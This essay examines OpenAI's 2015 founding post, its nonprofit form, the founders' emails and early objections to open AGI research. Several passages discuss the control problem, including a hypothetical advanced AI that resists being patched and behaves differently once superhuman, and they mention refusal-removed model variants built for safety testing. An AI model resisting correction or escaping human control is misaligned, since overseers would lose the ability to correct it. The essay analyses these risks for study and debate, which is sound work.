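# "Introducing OpenAI" (2015) and the case for a nonprofit AGI lab

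## What the founding post argued in 2015

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit research laboratory. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced its founding on 11 December in a short blog post, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015). They argued that a laboratory with no need to earn a return was the right kind of organisation to develop human-level AI for everyone's benefit. Most people in the field now call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a for-profit company, and a case over that change went to trial in 2026. What the founders did and did not commit to in 2015 therefore matters more now than they could have expected.

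Sutskever, the research director, had come from Google. Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same job at the payments company Stripe. The co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. The donors included Altman, Brockman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud computing arm, the Indian firm Infosys and YC's research arm. According to the post, they had committed $1 billion in total.

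The laboratory planned to use deep learning, in which programmers design a network that learns the procedure for a task from data, rather than writing out the procedure themselves. After decades on the margins, the technique had begun to give the best results in image recognition, speech transcription and translation. Human-level AI still looked remote to most observers. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, written from the field's main conference that week, described even a toddler's intelligence as well beyond the methods of the day.

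Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that much of this work took place at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, and in universities with close commercial ties. Higginbotham noted that the companies often published their findings, but that commercial interests steered the research. Google had also bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build general intelligence and that OpenAI's founders saw as the rival to beat. On launch day Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

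### What a nonprofit may and may not do

A nonprofit may charge for its work, pay good salaries and build up savings, but it has no owners and may not hand its surplus to the people who run or fund it. OpenAI's founding certificate, dated 8 December 2015, sets out these rules and is included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's attorney general. The corporation has no stock, so nobody can buy a share of it. Its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, which are to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. If it ever closes, whatever remains after debts must go to another charity or to a government. In return, OpenAI pays no federal income tax, and donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

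A charity has no shareholders who could sue its directors for neglecting its purpose. State attorneys general, acting for the public, are mainly responsible for enforcing that purpose. For this reason, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, addressed the attorneys general of California and Delaware as the company's primary regulators.

### The reasoning in the emails

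The founders did not explain in the post why the world needed another AI laboratory, but they did in emails, many of which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at YC. The technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would earn what a successful start-up pays.

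Altman's argument in the email is comparative and more modest than the public version. It requires only that the new laboratory be a better organization than Google to reach AGI first, even if it is not safe in any absolute sense. The argument also assumes, though Altman did not examine this in the email, that another serious competitor would change who reaches AGI first without making everybody hurry.

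According to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk testified that he distrusted Google because Larry Page, its co-founder, was unconcerned about AI wiping out humanity. He said the opposite of Google would be "an open-source nonprofit". Musk was recalling events from a decade earlier in his own lawsuit, so the 2015 emails are better evidence, and they do show that Google was the worry.

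On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". If it was unclear what that required, a board of five would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Whoever ran the research team would probably not sit on the board. Researchers would receive a competitive salary and a stake in YC, so they could get rich without their wealth depending on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. Which work to open-source and which to hold back would remain under discussion. Musk agreed to all of it.

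By November, Musk had doubts about making OpenAI a nonprofit. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes an exchange from 20 November 2015 in which Altman described a Delaware nonprofit and Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal". Musk objected in particular that combining a nonprofit salary with YC stock "muddies the alignment of incentives", although Altman had offered that arrangement as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. Musk thought a "standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better, meaning an ordinary company with shareholders and a charity beside it. The exchange is limited evidence, because Musk's reply is only a few lines long, OpenAI released it while defending itself against him, and three weeks later he was co-chair of the nonprofit. Still, it shows that at least one founder did not think the nonprofit form was obviously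 right.

The $1 billion figure came from an exchange two days later. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. So the figure was chiefly a signal to recruits and rivals, and nobody in the exchange based it on what the research would cost. The founders wrote in the post that they expected to spend "only a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, and donors eventually gave only a small part of it.

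"Introducing OpenAI" was also, at least in part, a job advertisement, though people have since read it as something like a constitution. On 8 December Musk wrote to Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Their drafts of the opening that day warned that the pay would be low compared with other offers, but the published version warns only that "the work is difficult". On the morning of the launch, Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and he asked Musk about raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

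### The argument in six premises

The founders stated four premises in their case for a nonprofit laboratory, but the case also depends on two they left unstated.

1. Human-level AI may come at a time nobody can predict, and could do society great good or great damage.
2. When it comes, a leading research institution must be able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest.
3. Freedom from financial obligations makes that possible.
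4. Publishing research and sharing patents spreads the benefit.
5. (Unstated.) Donations can keep a nonprofit at the frontier of research.
6. (Unstated.) The nonprofit form will bind the people who run it.

The post's stated premises show at most that a leading nonprofit lab would be good to have. Without enough donations, such a lab might not exist, or might trail the companies. Even a lab able to put the public first might not do so unless something holds it to its purpose.

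The founders used the field's history to argue that human-level AI is hard to predict. Early researchers had expected that a machine able to play chess would reveal how intelligence works in general, but they got a way of searching through enormous numbers of moves, which was little use for anything else. Deep learning then surprised people by achieving more than they expected. This is a sensible reason to doubt forecasts, and someone who thought human-level AI was many decades off could accept it. The founders also wrote that AI could do damage "if built or used incorrectly", which covers two dangers. A badly built AI might not do what its designers intend, while a well-built one might serve whoever controls it at everyone else's expense. The rest of the argument deals almost entirely with the second danger, since publishing research and having no shareholders do not in themselves make a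 machine behave as intended.

The post's premise about a leading institution leaves open who decides what a good outcome is. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, raised this question within days, in remarks that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) posted, and pointed out that some of the backers held libertarian views that the wider public might not share. Higginbotham welcomed the laboratory but regretted that nobody from government or social justice groups was involved. Under Altman's June plan, five people would have decided, three of them technology billionaires who had no announced role by December. OpenAI's 2017 registration form lists three directors: Altman, Musk and Christopher Clark, who was also the corporation's president.

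The founders wrote that, being free of financial obligations, "we can better focus on a positive human impact". They were careful to claim only that this focus becomes easier, which is plausible because directors who owe nothing to shareholders can shelve a profitable product that they think harmful. Lin was also correct to reply that removing a financial incentive does not remove every way for things to go wrong. Rivalry, ambition and dependence on a few rich donors all remain under a nonprofit structure. At OpenAI, some of the financial interest remained too. A February 2016 email from Brockman gives the founding team's package as a $275,000 salary plus 0.25% of YC's stock, the mixture Musk had objected to.

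The big companies already published a good deal of their research, so OpenAI's plan to share its own was not a large departure. OpenAI also offered to share any patents and planned to choose its research for the public's benefit. How widely published research spreads that benefit depends on who can use the results. A published method is most useful to those who already have the engineers and computers to apply it, and in 2015 these were largely the same big companies.

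Donations seemed adequate because the founders thought talent would be their main expense, and a charity with wealthy backers could hope to compete for it. Sutskever wrote to Musk in February 2016, in an email that OpenAI later published, that nobody could yet build human-level AI because key ideas were missing. He thought such ideas came from top people and that large clusters of computers mattered less. Even so, talent was expensive from the start. The day after the launch, the laboratory raised each founding member's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore counteroffers.

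The hardest premise to assess from the founding documents is that the nonprofit form would bind the organization. The certificate strictly limits private gain, but the bylaws, in force from 4 January 2016, leave nearly everything else to the directors. The directors are also the corporation's only members, so they alone elect and remove directors, amend the bylaws and vote on any change to the certificate. The nonprofit form therefore binds the directors to a broad purpose and forbids them to take the assets for themselves, but within those limits they oversee themselves unless an attorney general intervenes.

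### What the post leaves out

Several things people now associate with OpenAI's founding are missing from the post, including the term AGI. The founders wrote of "human-level AI", and the phrase "safe artificial general intelligence" appears on a later OpenAI "About" page.

"Introducing OpenAI" did not promise to open-source everything. It said researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers, blog posts or code, which advised staff but did not bind the organisation. OpenAI went further elsewhere. Its certificate of incorporation said it would seek to open-source technology "when applicable". According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, in 2016 that it would share the software it developed under open source licences. Altman went further still in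 a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy.

The post also does not promise that OpenAI will always remain a nonprofit. The founders described, in the present tense, what OpenAI was and hoped to become. As Reuters observed during the trial, the post does not use the word "charity" either. That omission matters little, since the certificate commits the corporation to "charitable and/or educational purposes". The certificate permanently dedicates the corporation's property to those purposes, but it does not rule out placing a company under the charity.

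"Introducing OpenAI" named two co-chairs but did not mention a board, its powers or how it would settle a hard case. In the email of 20 November, Altman had told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and that employment contracts would refer to this requirement. The bylaws of January 2016 contain no such clause.

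The founders acknowledged that AI could do great damage, but they named no team, agenda or budget for safety research, even though Altman had written in June that safety "should be a first-class requirement".

### "As is possible safely"

The post originally included one word about safety, "safely", which no longer appears. Conn (2015) reproduced the whole post on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review quoted the same words on 12 December. The page now on OpenAI's site, still dated 11 December 2015, reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

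The wording differs only slightly, but the original sentence makes safety a limit on how widely AI should spread, while the current one limits it only to what is feasible.

The date of the change is uncertain, but it may have been very early. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, has the shorter wording on 17 December, six days after the launch. This is weak evidence, because Alexander spliced two of the post's sentences together and changed a verb, and he could have trimmed the ending too. Someone also updated the Twitter handle at the foot of the page at some point, so the word may have been dropped in routine tidying. Nothing in the record shows why it was removed, so any motive would be speculation. The edit is also separate from the later removal of "safely" from the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings. The 2016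 and 2017 filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, still included the aim of helping the world "build safe AI technology".

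## Early objections to an open AGI lab, and what became of openness

The founders wrote in the post that AI should be widely distributed but did not explain why that would be safe. Musk and Altman gave their reasons in their launch interview with Steven Levy. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and that "probably many is good". Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* reproduces the passage in which he said he hoped AI would become an extension of each person, much as email and phone apps already are, and not a "large central intelligence that's kind of an other".

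Levy asked whether a "Dr. Evil" could use what OpenAI gave away. Altman answered that humanity keeps its villains in check because most people are good, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He was more afraid of a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day, and he went well beyond the post by saying that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

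The defence works if AIs do what their owners want, if no AI gets far ahead of the others, and if defending against a hostile AI is about as easy as attacking with one. Critics soon questioned all three assumptions.

### Alexander's careful and careless developers

Scott Alexander replied on 17 December in his Slate Star Codex essay. He thought Levy and the founders had assumed without justification that anybody could use a superintelligent AI. If Dr. Evil had such a system under control, Alexander wrote, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because that was more than they had any right to expect.

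He proposed a different race, between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if they start even. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, which is possible if the best researchers understand the danger and join the careful side. But if Dr. Good's team works out the principles of AI and publishes them, then holds off building the dangerous system until the tests are done, Dr. Amoral can download the plans, run them on a supercomputer and skip the tests. Publishing gives away the head start that would have given Dr. Good time to test, and the most careless developer with enough computing power then sets the pace for everyone.

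Alexander acknowledged that this matters most under two conditions. One is a hard takeoff, a jump from weak to superhuman AI so fast that there is little time to react. He imagined an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, by 1 February. He thought this possible because evolution took some twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. A small further change in the brain had made an enormous difference in ability. He wrote that researchers who reached cow-level AI might need little more than additional simulated neurons to reach superhuman AI. Giving everyone an AI would then be pointless, since almost no time would pass between the first useful system and one that nobody controlled.

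His other condition is that it is hard to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend, which is known as the control problem. When Google Maps directs drivers off a cliff, as it occasionally does, Google can patch it. An AI more capable than its makers might resist being patched, and tests done while it is only as intelligent as a cow may reveal little about how it will behave once it is superhuman.

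Alexander agreed that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control. Even then, he thought it would gain little, because competitors had overtaken Microsoft despite its dominance, and governments could break up or regulate an AI monopoly. He would not raise the risk of extinction to avoid a monopoly.

This is the least convincing part of the essay. Alexander assumed governments would notice a company becoming too powerful and stop it in time, and he treated a world run by Google as tolerable. A reader who thinks AI could keep a small group in power permanently will weigh the two dangers differently, but can still accept the argument about the head start.

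### Bostrom on the option to pause

Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* Alexander drew on, published a more cautious analysis in 2017, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He asked how publishing science and source code would affect the control problem and what he called the political problem of getting whoever holds advanced AI to use it for the common good.

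His main worry was that openness would make the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only data and computing power separate them, so more of them will be near the front at the end. Suppose a safety mechanism needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. Unless its lead is longer than six months, a developer that does this work will lose the lead to someone less careful. The same applies if safety reduces performance, for example if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

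Bostrom's version of the objection is stronger than Alexander's because it assumes only that rivals are close and that safety work takes time or reduces performance. It does not require a jump in AI capability within a month. Bostrom acknowledged that openness could also shorten the safety work, because outside experts may see dangers that a laboratory's own staff have convinced themselves do not exist.

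He gave Musk and Altman some credit on the political problem, because openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of advanced AI. But it also leaves more independent actors to coordinate, which could be disastrous if some future technology makes attack much cheaper than defence. His example was an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make and very expensive to protect against, where the well-meaning majority Altman counted on would be little help.

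Bostrom also answered the claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. He argued that having many AIs does not mean any of them would side with humanity. Many modern humans competed with one another, but this did little to protect other hominid species. AIs built from the same template might also share the same flaw, in which case having many of them would offer no protection. Open development makes a shared flaw more likely because laboratories can reuse one another's code.

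His conclusions were tentative. He expected openness to do good in the near term, and he favoured sharing safety techniques, goals and governance plans at any stage. But he thought sharing science and code in the final stages would probably increase existential risk. Krakovna (2016), who had read an earlier version of his paper, also argued for deciding case by case in *Clopen AI*. She considered papers and data fairly safe to share, but the complete code of an AGI extremely unsafe. She wanted the leading companies to agree on joint guidelines.

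### Data, rivalry and who decides

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning who chaired the conference where OpenAI launched, doubted that published algorithms would achieve much. In The Guardian's *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing* (2015), he compared an algorithm to a recipe, which still needs ingredients (data) and an oven (a vast computing facility). He suspected that Google and Facebook shared their algorithms freely because the companies' real value lay in their data about people.

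Lawrence's objection counts against premise 4, but it also counts against Alexander's argument. Dr. Amoral cannot do much with a published method without the data and computing needed to use it. Releasing a finished model is different, because the data and computing have already gone into it.

Patrick Lin asked who defines a good outcome and whether removing the profit motive is enough. These questions apply whether or not a laboratory publishes its research. Lin gave the example of Tesla, Musk's for-profit carmaker, which had tested unfinished self-driving software on public roads, a practice he found ethically questionable (MIT Technology Review, 2015). His point was about the judgement of the people in charge, which a different legal form does not change.

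In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman, a blogger who followed AI safety closely, objected to OpenAI's existence as much as to its openness. He argued that DeepMind had been the standout laboratory, with a lead comfortable enough that it could have stopped to check its work. A credible rival made that harder, and he wrote that competition made DeepMind more dangerous than before. His argument directly challenges the assumption behind Altman's first email to Musk, that a new competitor need not make everybody hurry.

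Several of Hoffman's readers pushed back in the comments, pointing out that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large AI groups before OpenAI existed, so there had never been a single leader with time to spare. One thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more to start a race, especially in Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind's position.

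### The private reply

Alexander's essay reached the founders within weeks. On 2 January 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court record warned Musk by email that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the danger. The correspondent linked to the essay and asked for counter-arguments, and Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange in full.

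Sutskever answered in under an hour. He fairly summarised the essay as arguing that if a hard takeoff occurs, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware", and he did not dispute this. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI gets closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

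The plan meets part of Alexander's objection, since a laboratory that stops publishing before the dangerous stage does not give Dr. Amoral the finished design. Bostrom saw an advantage in starting open and closing later, because early results will have spread widely by the end anyway. But he wrote that if a laboratory can reverse its openness, openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". People who fear a monopoly need the sharing to continue at the stage when Sutskever planned to stop it. From then on they would have to trust the laboratory's directors, so premise 4 depends on premise 6, that the nonprofit form will bind the people who run the laboratory.

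This was very different from Altman's public promise to Levy, but the founders did not keep the safety exception secret for long. In March 2016 a fact checker for *Wired* magazine asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman's draft answer, which Musk approved, was that this was best in the short term, but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". On an early "About" page, from when it had 60 staff, OpenAI said it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. It also pledged, "We will not keep information private for private benefit".

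The public could learn that openness had limits, but had less chance to learn that recruitment was a reason for OpenAI's openness at the time. When one of Hoffman's readers pointed to the founders' public caveats, Hoffman called the mixed messages "strategic ambiguity", which seems fair.

The email became important again in 2024, when Musk sued. Fortune (2024) reports that his complaint described OpenAI as a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI replied that Musk had always understood that the mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI", and quoted Sutskever's email as evidence. In the main text of the reply, the quotation stops just before the remark about recruitment. Musk did agree that OpenAI need not share the science, so OpenAI is right on that point. But Sutskever was discussing the danger of unsafe AI, and the email does not show that Musk accepted secrecy for commercial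 reasons.

### From GPT-2 to open weights

OpenAI first held back a major model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 was a language model, which learns to predict text and can therefore write it. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing, so it published a small version first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. The "About" page had led readers to expect roughly this, a delay for a stated safety reason followed by release.

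In 2015 Altman had defended openness as a way to have many AIs and no dominant one, but in 2022 he proposed it partly as a way to have fewer competitors. On 1 October 2022 he told the board by email that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, before the start-up Stability "or someone else does". Willison (2026) reproduced the email after it came out in Musk's lawsuit. Altman reasoned that the release would discourage rivals from publishing similarly powerful models and make investors less willing to back newcomers. It would also have given the public a useful free model.

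OpenAI did not release a language model of that kind for nearly three more years. Its GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI had already announced an exception for safety, but competition is much harder to reconcile with its pledge not to keep information private for private benefit, unless one assumes that whatever keeps OpenAI ahead is good for the public. By then OpenAI also had investors whose capital it needed.

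The next change came under pressure from a Chinese rival, DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman then said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the highest priority.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, which let anyone download their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it had released open-weight models of other kinds in between. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one came close to o4-mini, a small proprietary model, on reasoning tests and could run on a single high-end chip, while the smaller one needed 16 gigabytes of memory.

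Before the release, OpenAI tried to do what an attacker would do by training the larger model further on biology and cybersecurity data and making versions that would not refuse dangerous requests. In tests, even these versions did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework classes as high capability. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method. This is something like the process for withholding results that Alexander had hoped the founders would have, but OpenAI used it to release models that were not its best. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that the company kept its most valuable intellectual property to itself.

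In late 2026 OpenAI's strongest models remain closed, and people reach them through its products. OpenAI argues that this still spreads the benefit. In its 2024 reply to Musk, it pointed to a free version that hundreds of millions of people used every day, and to users such as farm advisers in Kenya and India. Those benefits are real and probably reach more people than a research paper or a file of weights would. But they do not replace the many independent AIs Altman described to Levy, because all these people depend on one company's model. The company can change the model, raise the price or withdraw access, and no user can run a separate copy as a check on it.

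### Did openness cause the race?

The critics' most dramatic scenario, a hard takeoff, has not happened. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, but AI had already been well past the level of a cow a month earlier. It had improved in public view for years, and developers had time to find faults in one model before building the next. Alexander had offered the hard takeoff as a possibility, not a forecast, and slow progress so far does not guarantee slow progress from here. He was also closer to the truth than many experts in guessing that much of the improvement would come from size alone.

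The race that Alexander, Bostrom and Hoffman feared has happened. Openness contributed to it but probably was not the main cause. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, in 2017, and very likely would have done so even if OpenAI had never existed. OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed competitors that models kept improving as they got larger. Yet competition intensified most after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a closed product, in November 2022. Rivals could see that it worked and that people wanted it without having its code.

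Hoffman's objection has therefore held up better than the objections to publishing, because it also applies to a secretive laboratory. The founders' emails support it. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI must hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Hoffman's readers were right that other companies would have competed anyway, so nobody can say how much later the race would have come without OpenAI, but it is hard to argue that OpenAI slowed it.

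In 2015 Altman expected AIs to keep one another in check, but OpenAI's leaders now say that competition needs limits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman still credit competition with helping to "prevent a concentration of power", but they also want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Each laboratory would have to show that its safeguards work before crossing the next threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

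The proposal is meant to restore the option to pause, which Bostrom thought a close race would remove. A laboratory that stops for six months of safety work loses nothing to rivals who have agreed to stop at the same threshold, but they would need a way to tell where that threshold is. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

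Agreeing on a measure may be easier than getting everyone to join. Bostrom had warned that coordination becomes harder as the number of capable developers grows, and there are many more of them now than in 2015. A limit that binds only the laboratories willing to sign would leave the careful ones waiting while less scrupulous developers catch up.

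## Why donations were not enough: the capped-profit company and the 2023 board crisis

Staying competitive in AI research cost far more than OpenAI's donors ever gave. In its 2024 reply to Musk, OpenAI said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The total was roughly $135 million, compared with the $1 billion announced at the launch. In November 2017, Musk complained to Brockman that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing, according to Brockman's private journal, excerpted in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). If Musk's 70% figure was right, most of the other donors' money came later.

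Premise 5, that donations can keep a nonprofit at the frontier of research, failed because the research became much more expensive. The shortfall in pledged donations does not by itself refute the premise, since the pledge had always been partly for show.

### Why computing became the main cost

In early 2016 Sutskever thought good people mattered more than large clusters of computers. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, and he explained why in an update to Musk that OpenAI later released. A big cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up a single large experiment, so university groups could compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to join hundreds of processors together to run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly. He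 estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

OpenAI had seen this in its own work on Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Each experiment on a simplified one-on-one version already used more than a thousand processor cores. Sutskever expected experiments on the full game to be at least ten times larger.

A month later he turned this into a budget. Breakthroughs had tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, he wrote, because researchers lose track of the experiment if training takes longer and choose a bigger model if it takes less. Hardware speed therefore limits which experiments researchers will try. He estimated that Google's main AI group had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used for deep learning, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and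 $5–6 million to run over the next year. After that, spending would have to grow exponentially, but he believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI.

The $10 billion figure was thus an extrapolation, made while Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing. The immediate need was much smaller. In November 2017, Brockman put the upper limit for 2018 at $150 million and said that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Still, spending $150 million in one year would have used up about everything the donors ever gave.

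### The 2017 negotiations

By July 2017 Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all doubted that OpenAI should stay a nonprofit. Brockman proposed three stages: a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and then a government project, for which he wrote the date as "??". In August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

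On a call in September, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that was a "B-corp or C-corp or something". They used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Sutskever considered keeping the nonprofit beside an ordinary company, but liked this less because the company would not be "beholden" to the mission. Musk said the nonprofit "should still exist in some form".

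Musk's lawyers later quoted the words about philanthropy to show that Musk wanted OpenAI to remain a charitable endeavour. OpenAI replied by publishing the rest of the notes, which show Musk looking for a way to move OpenAI into a for-profit form. But OpenAI goes too far when it writes that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". The nonprofit now controls the company, and the notes of the call don't mention which of the two would be in charge.

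The talks ended over control. Musk wanted more than half of the equity, to be chief executive, and to appoint four directors to the other founders' three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people and his influence to shrink to 25%. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the proposed company.

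Five days later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They also admitted that they had not pressed him on control earlier because they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. This admission, from two founders who were trying to set up a for-profit, is some of the best evidence for premise 3, that freedom from financial obligations helps people put the public first.

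Musk answered within ten minutes that they could leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would pay nothing more until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool giving them "free funding" for a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Reid Hoffman, one of the original donors, covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money.

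### Two readings of Brockman's journal

According to OpenAI, Musk then asked Brockman and Sutskever to show their commitment to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time, and signing a promise not to poach staff. They were still considering this on 6 November, when Brockman wrote in his journal, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and added, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

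Musk's side reads these lines as a confession that the two were hiding their plans, and other lines in the same entry support that reading. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit without him. He added that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it in his absence.

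OpenAI answers that Brockman was explaining to himself why they should not make the promise, and that they never made it. The company says Musk and his staff already knew that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a B-corp. The notes also record Sutskever as willing to be "made happy in the non-profit world". Brockman ranked a for-profit with suitable controls first and a well-funded nonprofit second.

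On the promise, OpenAI's reading fits the words better, since a person planning to deceive has little reason to worry that a statement might turn into a lie. It does less to explain why Brockman expected Musk's complaint about honesty to be correct. The notes do not settle what Musk was told, but they show that after less than two years, two of OpenAI's leaders thought the nonprofit form was worth keeping if it could raise the money, and worried about what they owed Musk. At least in the published extracts, Brockman did not ask what they owed the public, for whose benefit the charity held its assets.

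In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens, a plan that involved a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI says Musk agreed at first. By the end of the month he had rejected the idea because he thought it would damage OpenAI's credibility, and had written that the laboratory was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, but the staff did not want to work there, and he resigned in February.

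Brockman's reply to Musk that January bears on premise 5. He reported that people who believed AGI might arrive within ten years had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". He still wanted OpenAI to "try our best to remain a non-profit", because he thought the moral high ground was its biggest tool.

### What the Charter added

OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles for carrying out its mission, in April 2018. OpenAI defined AGI there as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest. Humanity cannot sue to enforce one, so enforcement is left to the attorneys general.

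The Charter also addresses critics' fear of a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. The project would then have one less rival, and so more time for testing.

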